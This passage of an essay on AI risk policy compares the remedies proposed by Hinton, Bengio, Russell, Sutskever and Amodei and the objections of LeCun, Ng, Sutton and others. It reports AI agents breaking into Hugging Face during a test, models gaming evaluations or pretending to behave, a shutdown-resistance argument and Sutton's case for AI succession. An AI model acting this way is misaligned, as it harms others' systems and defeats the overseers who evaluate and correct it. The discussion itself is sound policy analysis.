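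The clearest damage comes from partisan politics. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In an experiment with 4,260 Americans, published in 2023, Floyd Jiuyun Zhang showed some of them news of the endorsement. Trump supporters who saw it trusted *Nature* much less and were less willing to read its articles about Covid-19 vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly rose. Backing a candidate is much more partisan than backing a policy, but the result shows that a scientific institution can lose readers on an unrelated subject by making a political statement.

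Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust in scientists was fairly high, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 52% thought scientists should be more involved in making policy, and only 23% thought they should not actively advocate specific policies. Many of the rest had no firm view, so this shows acceptance of advocacy more than demand for it. People can also approve of advocacy in general but resent it when a scientist opposes something they like, as the nuclear result suggests.

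### From climate science to AI

These results are mildly encouraging for Hinton and Bengio, but they are hard to apply to AI. The fictional scientist in Kotcher's experiment belonged to a field that largely agrees about the cause of global warming, whereas the most senior AI researchers disagree about loss of control. A listener who dislikes Bengio's policy can find a Turing Award winner who rejects it, so advocacy probably hurts a scientist's credibility more in AI.

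The Annenberg surveys found that AI scientists also start with less trust, particularly on whether they avoid unintended consequences. Advocacy might help with this, because someone who distrusts AI scientists as careless may think better of one who asks for limits on his own field. Climate scientists don't get that benefit, because people already expect them to want lower emissions.

The effect of party loyalty is the hardest to predict. Liberals and conservatives gave AI scientists similar ratings in early 2025, but that was before Trump's remark about "hoaxes" and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. If AI safety becomes a cause of the left, Zhang's experiment with *Nature* may be a better guide than Kotcher's experiment with Facebook posts.

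All of this research also measures the opinions of the general public, while Bengio's assessments are written mainly for governments. A diplomat who distrusts him has staff who can look for slanted passages, and may have political reasons to announce that they found some. No experiment has tested his situation, in which the same person leads a supposedly neutral assessment and campaigns on its subject. Researchers could easily run one by giving officials the same ten pages on loss of control, telling half the officials that the chair had called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and comparing how much of the text each group believed.

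## What the scientists who warn want done

People who share Bengio's fears about AI propose at least six remedies, so an official who fully accepted his assessments would still have to choose among them. Hinton wants regulators to approve models before companies release them. Bengio wants licences, compulsory insurance and a safer kind of AI. Russell wants developers to prove that their systems will stay within set limits. All three support prohibiting superintelligence for now, whereas Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, founded a company to build it safely. Dario Amodei wants the leading companies to slow down together.

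### Approval before release

Hinton does not expect AI development to stop. In an October 2026 interview summarised by Huxiu, he said that AI was already too useful and profitable, and that some companies and countries would carry on even if others waited. He often compares regulation to a steering wheel, whereas most people think of it as brakes. His model for regulation is the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has produced enough evidence that it is safe. AI companies mostly release products first and fix them later, so the public finds many of the faults.

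The main difficulty is timing, because a model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which a rule about release would not have prevented. Hinton seems aware of this, since he told the interviewer that a stored model does nothing and that the danger begins when a company runs it for testing. Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem by requiring companies to get permission before they give a new drug to the first volunteers. The AI equivalent would be an outside check before a company uses a powerful model internally. Hinton and his co-authors asked policymakers to consider such a check in a GovAI paper of September 2026. It would be much more intrusive than a check on finished products.

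Approval also depends on tests that a clever system can't fool. Hinton worries that training by reward may teach a model to pass an evaluation without making it behave well at other times. If he is right, a regulator could approve a dangerous model in good faith.

Hinton doubts that people can control something much cleverer than themselves by force in the long run, so he wants AI that takes human welfare as its own goal. In August 2025 he compared the relationship he hopes for to a mother's with her baby, the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Huxiu reports that he would start with the training data, showing a model good conduct first and the rest of the world later. Current models learn from human writing, including its lies and cruelty, and developers then try to train the bad habits away. Hinton likened this to raising a child among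 liars and then telling it to be honest. Governments can pay for this research, but they can't ensure that it succeeds within the one or two years he thinks are left to prepare.

### Licences, insurance and Scientist AI

Bengio's licences would require developers to get approval from independent experts before training a model and again before deploying it. He does not trust companies to make these decisions themselves, because in a race the company that stops to check falls behind. But the experts could not test a model before it was trained. At that stage they could examine the developer's security, its methods and the behaviour of its earlier models, and would have to guess the rest.

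Compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect AI systems closely and developers a financial reason to be careful. If an insurer thinks a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, it has to charge at least $50 million a year to break even. A developer who halves the chance should save about $25 million a year. Insurance works less well for the largest disasters. The United States has limited the nuclear industry's liability since 1957, currently to roughly $16 billion, because private insurers would not cover the worst case. Premiums would also leave out the risk of human extinction, the outcome Bengio fears most, because no insurer would pay a claim after it.

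Licences would restrict what companies may build. Bengio has also proposed a kind of AI that he thinks they should build, called Scientist AI, which is LawZero's main project. He and his colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Most companies are developing agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning that it would have no goals and would only explain and predict. One part would generate theories that might explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

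Such a system could work as a guardrail on someone else's agent. Before the agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance of harm by averaging over all the theories it took seriously:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data).

Suppose the guardrail gives a 90% probability to a theory on which the action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 10% to a theory on which the chance is 20%. The weighted average is about 2.1%. The design is cautious because it includes the less likely theory in the calculation. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the most likely theory would allow it.

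Scientist AI faces two serious objections. The first is that a system that only answers questions may lose customers to agents, which get work done. Using it as a guardrail avoids part of this problem, but it would have to understand a very capable agent's plans quickly enough to be worth using. The second objection is that anyone can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Scientist AI would therefore still need rules about who may use it and how, which is probably why Bengio also campaigns for licences.

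### Proof and red lines

Russell thinks the field made a mistake when it began giving machines fixed goals. Such a machine has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't reach its goal while off. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed building machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are.

He and three colleagues at Berkeley used a small mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) to show why uncertainty helps. Let *U* be the value to a person of an action a robot might take. The robot can act at once, which is worth E[*U*] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person decide. If she always approves good actions and stops bad ones, letting her decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than either alternative.

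Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 6, so the robot should let the person control the switch. But if the person decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* exceeds 40%. A robot that was certain of the answer would gain nothing by asking. The model shows that a machine can have a reason to accept correction, but it doesn't show how to train a large neural network to reason this way.

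Russell proposes a policy that doesn't depend on his own AI design. Governments would name some plainly unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. A developer would have to show with very high confidence that its system would never behave in these ways. He chose red lines that are easy to state and chose them so that it is easy to tell when a system has crossed one. He argues that a company that can't stop its product from crossing them doesn't understand the product well enough to sell it.

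Nobody can give such a proof for today's leading models, which consist of enormous numbers of learned connections. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose co-authors included Russell and Bengio, described what a proof would need: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a precise statement of what counts as harm, and a way to verify that the system avoids it. The first two are extremely hard to produce outside narrow tasks, so a strict proof requirement would keep every current frontier model off the market. Russell regards that as the developers' problem, but legislators would have to explain to voters why the AI they use at work had become illegal.

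### Forbidding superintelligence, or building it safely

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 would forbid only systems that don't exist yet, so its supporters can keep today's AI. But developers approach superintelligence by building a somewhat better model each time. A government would have to pick a measurable point at which to stop them, which the statement doesn't specify.

Enforcing a ban would also require finding anyone who ignored it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on AI risk since the early 2000s, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that would cover any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors. Thousands of firms and universities own that much. At a conference in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, another speaker,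 answered that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026). His claim is probably too strong for a ban limited to the largest training runs, which need huge data centres that are hard to hide, but it becomes fairer as better methods let people do more with fewer chips.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence. He reasoned that a laboratory with nothing to sell in the meantime would not have to rush releases. The founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

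Outsiders can't easily check that promise, because they can't test a system that hasn't been released. If the founders wrongly believed their safety work was ahead, the world might find out from the finished system. Sutskever has moved some way from the plan. He told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does and react.

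### Pacing the frontier

Amodei published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other is the Hugging Face break-in, which he thinks could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable and just as badly aligned. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

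GovAI's paper shows how the first process might keep accelerating. It uses a quantity *r* that compares how fast AI adds research effort with how fast new discoveries become harder to make. Progress slows down if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. The paper cites central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The paper stresses that the data are limited. Training runs that take three months or more, or a shortage of chips for experiments, could prevent the acceleration.

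Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not follow in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
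3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

He does not want to halt training. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

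The second step has a legal obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel, and Wood reports that Amodei conceded he would need antitrust exemptions. The third may be harder. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Amodei also wants to keep American restrictions on selling chips to China, so he is asking China to cooperate with countries that are trying to hold it back. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, argues that other countries are unlikely to cooperate with a system that the advanced economies designed without them.

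In November, Amodei (2026) turned his plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from being sued. Both positions weaken the suspicion that he wants a mild federal law to shield Anthropic from tougher ones.

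Hinton gave the September plan an A, and an A+ for the courage to publish it. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely and supports much of the plan, thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from good enough. He adds that by racing towards superintelligence, Anthropic encourages its competitors to do the same.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who acts | What it limits | What triggers the limit | Openly released models |
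|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: approval | A regulator like the one for medicines | Release of frontier models | Too little evidence of safety | Opposes release of the largest models |
| Bengio: licences and insurance | Governments, independent experts, insurers | Training and deployment | Experts are not persuaded that a system is safe | Release only if outside experts accept the risk |
| Bengio: Scientist AI | Researchers, including LawZero | Actions of AI agents | Estimated chance of harm is above a set level | Users could remove the guardrail |
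| Russell: proof and red lines | Developers, with regulators checking | Systems that might cross a red line | No proof, or a crossing after release | No exemption |
| Superintelligence statement | Governments | Development of superintelligence | Applies at once; ends with scientific consensus and public support | Not mentioned |
| Sutskever: direct construction | One private company | The company's own releases | The company's judgment | No rule proposed |
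| Amodei: pacing | Companies, then democracies, then all major powers | Speed of progress, above all by AI that improves AI | Safety work falls behind capabilities | Same compulsory tests as closed models; no ban |

Hinton and Amodei disagree sharply about open-weights models, which the last column doesn't show. Hinton has compared releasing the weights of large models (the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy) to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls such models a public good as long as they have no dangerous capabilities, and says Anthropic never asked for a ban. He wants compulsory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, as ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports. The two men may differ little in practice on frontier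 models, because open releases can't be recalled and a strict test would probably stop most of them for that reason.

### Where the differences come from

The scientists' views on how far careful work by developers can reduce the risk explain their proposals better than their estimates of the probability of catastrophe do. Hinton's range for that probability is wide enough to include the estimates of almost everyone who wants limits. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on this. Russell and Bengio doubt that care is enough with the present kind of system, so they want a different kind.

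Amodei's change of mind shows how beliefs about timing affect which policies people support. He opposed a pause in 2023 and asked for a slowdown in 2026, though his hopes for AI and his distrust of authoritarian governments had hardly changed. By then he believed that dangerous capabilities were months away and that researchers could make good use of any delay. Beliefs about timing also affect which research seems worthwhile. Scientist AI and Russell's proofs could take many years, so they are a poor main plan for someone who expects the crisis in 2027.

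Trust in other governments can divide people who agree on every risk. Suppose two advisers both think that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the democracies' laboratories carry on carefully, 2% if every country stops, and 20% if only the democracies stop and less careful rivals take over. If *s* is the chance that the others will join, stopping is better when

2*s* + 20(1 − *s*) < 10,

which means that *s* has to be above 56%. An adviser who thinks China would join with a probability of 70% should favour a halt, and one who says 30% should oppose it. The figures are invented, but the argument resembles Amodei's. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. A reliable way to verify that others had stopped would remove most of the 20% case, since a country could wait for proof before it stopped. This is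 a strong reason for people on both sides to pay for research on verification.

Some of the disagreement is about values. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could halve that number, a one-year delay would mean some 30 million more deaths, or just under 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only those people, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks slowing down would cut the risk by much more than that can share Amodei's concern for the sick and still want a longer delay than he does. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the same delay for an even smaller cut in risk.

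Hinton and Sutskever differ about whom AI should care for. According to Huxiu, Hinton puts human beings first and denies that greater intelligence would give machines a moral right to replace them. Sutskever told Patel that it might be easier to build AI that cares about all sentient life, because the AI would be sentient too. If he is right that AI would be sentient, most of the beings such a system cared about might eventually be machines. Experiments can't determine whether people should accept this, and the superintelligence statement's demand for public support is one way to leave the choice to them.

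### Whether the disagreement discredits the warnings

For the most part, science doesn't settle the policy, since a minister can accept every finding about today's models and still have to decide how far to trust Beijing, Anthropic or her own regulators. But some of the questions that divide the proposals are technical. Researchers could find out whether Scientist AI can compete with AI agents, or whether a test can detect a model that is pretending to behave. The answers would make some proposals look much better than others.

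Scientists can disagree about what to do and still agree that frontier AI is dangerous, so their disagreement is not a reason for governments to do nothing. Every proposal except Sutskever's original plan would take some decisions away from the company that profits from them.

The scientists have no agreed remedy, which an opponent could easily use as a reason to wait, though the best-known dismissals make other arguments. Trump denied the danger, and Kratsios rejected global governance regardless of what the scientists proposed. Pelosi cited Li against SB 1047, but Li was an opponent of the bill, not someone who shared Hinton's fear and preferred a different remedy. Critics have more often pointed to a gap between one person's alarm and his own remedy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning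 the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. This criticism applies less to Hinton and Bengio, since neither runs a company that trains frontier models.

### The shared minimum

On the other reading, the proposals overlap enough to support a norm. Most of them include independent testing of the most capable models and prompt reporting of incidents. GovAI's paper is the best evidence, because Hinton, Bengio and Barto wrote it with senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask policymakers to consider standard reports on how far AI has automated AI research, evaluation by outsiders, and incident reports. They also suggest preparing tools to verify any later agreement on the pace of AI development. Russell was not an author, but he had co-written the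 *Science* paper that asked for thorough access for auditors. Sutskever's founding plan did not mention outside tests.

Support extends well beyond the laureates. In a letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown now. Supporters of a prohibition and those who want to preserve the option of a brief pause both need these tools, so they can work together for years before they have to argue about using them.

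A duty to test and report is also easier to state and check than a duty to be safe, which should help it spread. A journalist or a foreign government can find out whether a company gave evaluators access and how many days it took to disclose a break-in. If companies begin to apologise for late reports, they probably recognise the norm.

Scientists who agree on testing can still disagree about who chooses the evaluator and what follows from a failed test. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Under Bengio's proposal, experts could refuse a licence. If the company picks the evaluator and nothing happens when a model fails, the test provides information but doesn't restrict the company. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf argues that banks listen to supervisors because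 the government can impose heavy penalties. Amodei had already accepted part of this argument in June 2026, when he wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to binding rules like those for aircraft.

The accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026 shows how little the minimum can require. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei was more favourable and noted that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump had called the warnings "hoaxes" two weeks before he signed, which suggests that almost anyone can accept audits, at least while nobody has to act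 on the results.

Minimum requirements such as incident reporting could lead to stronger rules or take their place. The *Science* paper proposed rules that tighten automatically as capabilities grow, and incident reports would give governments the evidence they need for such rules. But requiring reports could also let a government say that it had dealt with the problem. California's SB 53 kept SB 1047's reporting duties but dropped its ban on risky releases.

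## Eminent researchers who reject the warnings

LeCun opposes licensing frontier AI or slowing it down because he thinks the danger these measures address isn't real. Several other prominent researchers also want governments to stop listening to the warnings, but their reasons often contradict his, so an official who groups them all as "sceptics" will misunderstand most of them. Sutton expects machines to take over from people and thinks we should welcome it. Andrew Ng complains about who profits from the fear. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticised large language models well before Hinton did, think the warnings make the companies' products look more powerful than they are.

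### Whether good design removes the danger

LeCun's first argument is that present systems lack what they would need to control humanity. He told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. Outside mathematics and software, he said, today's systems only replay knowledge people have already gathered. They learn from stored information and don't understand the physical world well enough to act in it as people do. He thinks no system could suddenly appear with the power to rule, because progress comes gradually and in many fields.

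LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and software, are a problem for his argument. OpenAI's agent needed only software skills to break into Hugging Face, and AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio argues that a system could become dangerous without matching people at everything. He says that if it matched the best AI researchers, its owner could run hundreds of thousands of copies to work on whatever AI still lacked, including robotics. LeCun thinks AI still needs a new kind of system and could reply that extra researchers can't do much to speed up the discovery of a missing idea, though neither man can yet prove his case.

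LeCun's second argument is that machines will have only the drives people design into them. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce this drive. In a debate on LeCun's Facebook page, Russell countered that even a machine built only to fetch coffee would have a reason to resist being switched off. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. LeCun replied that people able to build such a machine would hardly be stupid enough to give it a goal without safeguards.

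Bengio's essay explains why he doesn't trust the safeguards. Suppose developers give a system a main goal *G* and a safety rule *S* in ordinary language. If the system can easily reach *G* under every reasonable reading of *S*, nothing goes wrong. If it can't, it has a reason to look for a reading of *S* that permits what it was going to do anyway, much as a company's lawyers search a tax code. The better the system is at solving problems, the more such readings it will find. Bengio also points out that engineers design the procedure by which a neural network learns, rather than designing its behaviour directly.

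The events of 2026 make LeCun's position harder to defend than he admits. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that better-designed test environments would have stopped them. He is right about much of this, since OpenAI had told its models to exploit software flaws and had loosened the usual safeguards. But in 2019 his reassurance assumed that developers would be too sensible to do such things. If a leading laboratory built a test environment as badly as he says, that is a reason to expect more accidents.

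LeCun also said in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Aviation became safe partly because regulators certify aircraft before passengers board them, so the comparison supports something close to the approval Hinton wants. LeCun could answer that regulators certify finished aircraft and leave research alone, a distinction that would be reasonable if research systems stayed inside the laboratory.

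Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley who now works in Paris, agrees with LeCun about the incidents. He has taught people on both sides, supervising Ng's doctorate and Bengio's postdoctoral research. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for *Libération*, Cerf (2026) asked him why Hinton was so worried. Jordan said Hinton believes scientists have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, then copy it, pool what the copies learn and get exponential growth. Jordan found none of these steps credible.

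Hinton's argument differs somewhat from this. He became alarmed when he decided that backpropagation might learn better than the brain does, so his case doesn't require anyone to have understood the brain. Copying and pooling are also routine, since companies train one model across thousands of chips and serve identical copies to millions of users. Jordan's objection is stronger against the last step, from pooled learning to runaway growth, for which the evidence is preliminary even according to the paper that Hinton co-signed in September.

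Jordan was also wrong to suggest that employees who resign with a warning already have their stock options, at least in the case of Coxon's shares in Anthropic. His best remark, which Hinton could also make, was that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong.

### Ng on fear and open models

Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being harmless. Universities and small firms need access to a model to study and adapt it, and a licensing system designed in a panic could take that access away even if the scientists' fears were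 sincere.

Hinton replied on Twitter that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a theory about big companies. Ng accepted that Hinton was sincere but still thought that talk of extinction did more harm than good, because it put students off the field and encouraged bad regulation. The exchange largely settled the question of Hinton's motives but did not resolve Ng's claim about consequences.

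Bengio conceded in his essay that releasing models openly probably did more good than harm at the time, mainly because it let academics study safety. He expected the balance to change as models improved, and he asked whether company heads or elected governments should decide when it had. He also rejected the idea that good people's AI systems would protect against bad ones by outnumbering them, because an attacker can choose the weapon and strike first. If the weapon were an engineered virus, people might die while defenders were still looking for a treatment.

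Ng's argument is a good reason to write narrow rules and to ask who drafted them, but it is irrelevant to whether a future system could escape control.

### Sutton and succession

Sutton is the odd one out, because he accepts most of what Hinton predicts. He set out the argument in four steps for Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No authority represents all of humanity and can impose one view of what should happen.
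2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes from these that power will pass to AI or to humans enhanced by it. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he had already urged people to prepare for this. He compares the machines to children, whom parents try to give good values but don't expect to command forever. He asks why we should want to keep machines subservient if they become greater than we are.

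His first step is a forecast about politics, on which a computer scientist has no special authority. The four steps also do not establish his conclusion. Even if succession were certain in the long run, people could reasonably want it later or on better terms, just as they want medicine although death is certain. Nobody has asked the other eight billion people involved what they want. The comparison with children holds only if the successors would resemble us in ways that matter, and nobody knows whether they would experience anything.

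Bengio treats views of this kind as a danger in themselves. He writes in his essay that the simplest way for an AI system to acquire a strong drive for self-preservation is for someone to give it one. He has in mind a small minority who would welcome AI overlords, perhaps because they value intelligence more than humanity. Sutton has not proposed this, but a journalist who quotes him as an expert who thinks people will keep control of AI reverses his position.

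### How fast institutions can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, made a more moderate case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting those products adopted. Electric motors did little for factory output for decades, until owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work. Hospitals and banks adopt AI slowly too, partly because mistakes can have serious consequences and regulators oversee them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to notice problems and adapt.

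They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a very capable system can do only what its owners let it do, and that security engineers have long experience of restricting permissions, monitoring behaviour and building in automatic cut-offs. They therefore prefer resilience, which includes better computer security and incident reporting, to policies that keep powerful models in a few hands. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but still think human and organisational change will determine the speed of AI's effects.

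This is probably the hardest dissent for Hinton and Bengio to answer, because it contains so many concessions. Their best reply is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. OpenAI was still testing the agent that broke into Hugging Face, and no hospital or bank had adopted it. A company that uses its own models to build better ones also doesn't have to wait for anybody else to reorganise.

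Kapoor and his co-authors could cite the same incident for their own view, since tighter permissions would probably have contained the agent and the damage was small. They and Bengio disagree about whether automated research could give a system great power before it had to wait for factories, experiments and officials. Until someone can answer that, both sides have reason to support incident reporting.

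### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Gebru helped lead Google's research on AI ethics until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She had written it with Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. After the pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper, four of the paper's authors published a statement objecting to the letter. They said that the harms come from people and companies exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They also said that writing about "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to their products.

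That point about responsibility has held up. Headlines about a "rogue" agent in 2026 made it a little easier to forget that OpenAI's staff had set the task. The point is compatible with Hinton's fear, though, because a company can be fully to blame for a system it can't control.

The better-known version of the argument is that talk of catastrophe uses up all the attention. Alex Hanna and Bender made it in *Scientific American* in 2023, and so did the editors of *Nature*. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the editors as calling narratives about existential risk "fearmongering". Its title refers to the usual answer, that the worse a possible catastrophe would be, the less likely it has to be before people should discuss it. People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe for the same reason, and he replies that nobody tells climate campaigners to keep quiet for the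 sake of the campaign against child labour. He thinks both camps want public oversight of AI and that their quarrel helps the companies that don't.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines found no consistent sign that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harms slightly higher than people who read no headlines. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction, as people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But with 69 hypotheses registered across the studies, a few such results can be expected by chance. This one narrowly missed significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

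Hanna and Bender also worried about the effects on regulators and research funding, which the experiments didn't measure. Britain's House of Lords, at least, seems not to have been distracted. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The same article argues that wealthy people in rich countries use talk of extinction to attract investment, while poorer countries suffer harms that are already visible. A survey of British and American readers can't settle that claim.

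### What AI researchers believe

Hinton and Ng discussed catastrophic risk in June 2023 and agreed that AI scientists ought to reach a consensus on it, as climate scientists had on warming. A few months later, AI Impacts and its collaborators carried out the largest survey of its kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. Three random subsets of them each answered a different question about the worst outcome, described in the survey as "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

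| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Mentioning a mechanism seems to have made the danger easier to imagine. Wording affected the dates even more. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. They conclude that even the combined answers are not an accurate guide to what will happen.

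About 15% of the people contacted took part, which is normal for such surveys but allows for large errors. If 45% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the true share among all the researchers contacted could range from about 7%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to about 92%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but the response rate alone can't rule them out.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines all said much the same thing, that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is a median, which describes a divided group poorly. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an earlier survey with the same median for extremely bad outcomes, 25% of researchers put the chance at zero, 48% put it at 10% or more, and only about a quarter were in between.

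About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones. Some 70% wanted society to give safety research more priority. Respondents were split on speed, with 35% saying they would have felt most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly, 38% if it went faster and 27% if its pace stayed the same. Opinion may have shifted since then. According to Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but a year of AI agents escaping would be a plausible cause.

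Field (2025) looked for the reasons behind the split in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 took part in his survey. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These views are compatible, and at least a fifth of respondents must have held both, so they did not divide neatly into two opposing camps.

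Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of his respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that funded the survey. Field had his respondents read a short passage, which for some was an excerpt from Russell, and found no clear change in their opinions. Field's explanation also can't apply to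 LeCun, who was arguing with Russell about instrumental convergence in 2019.

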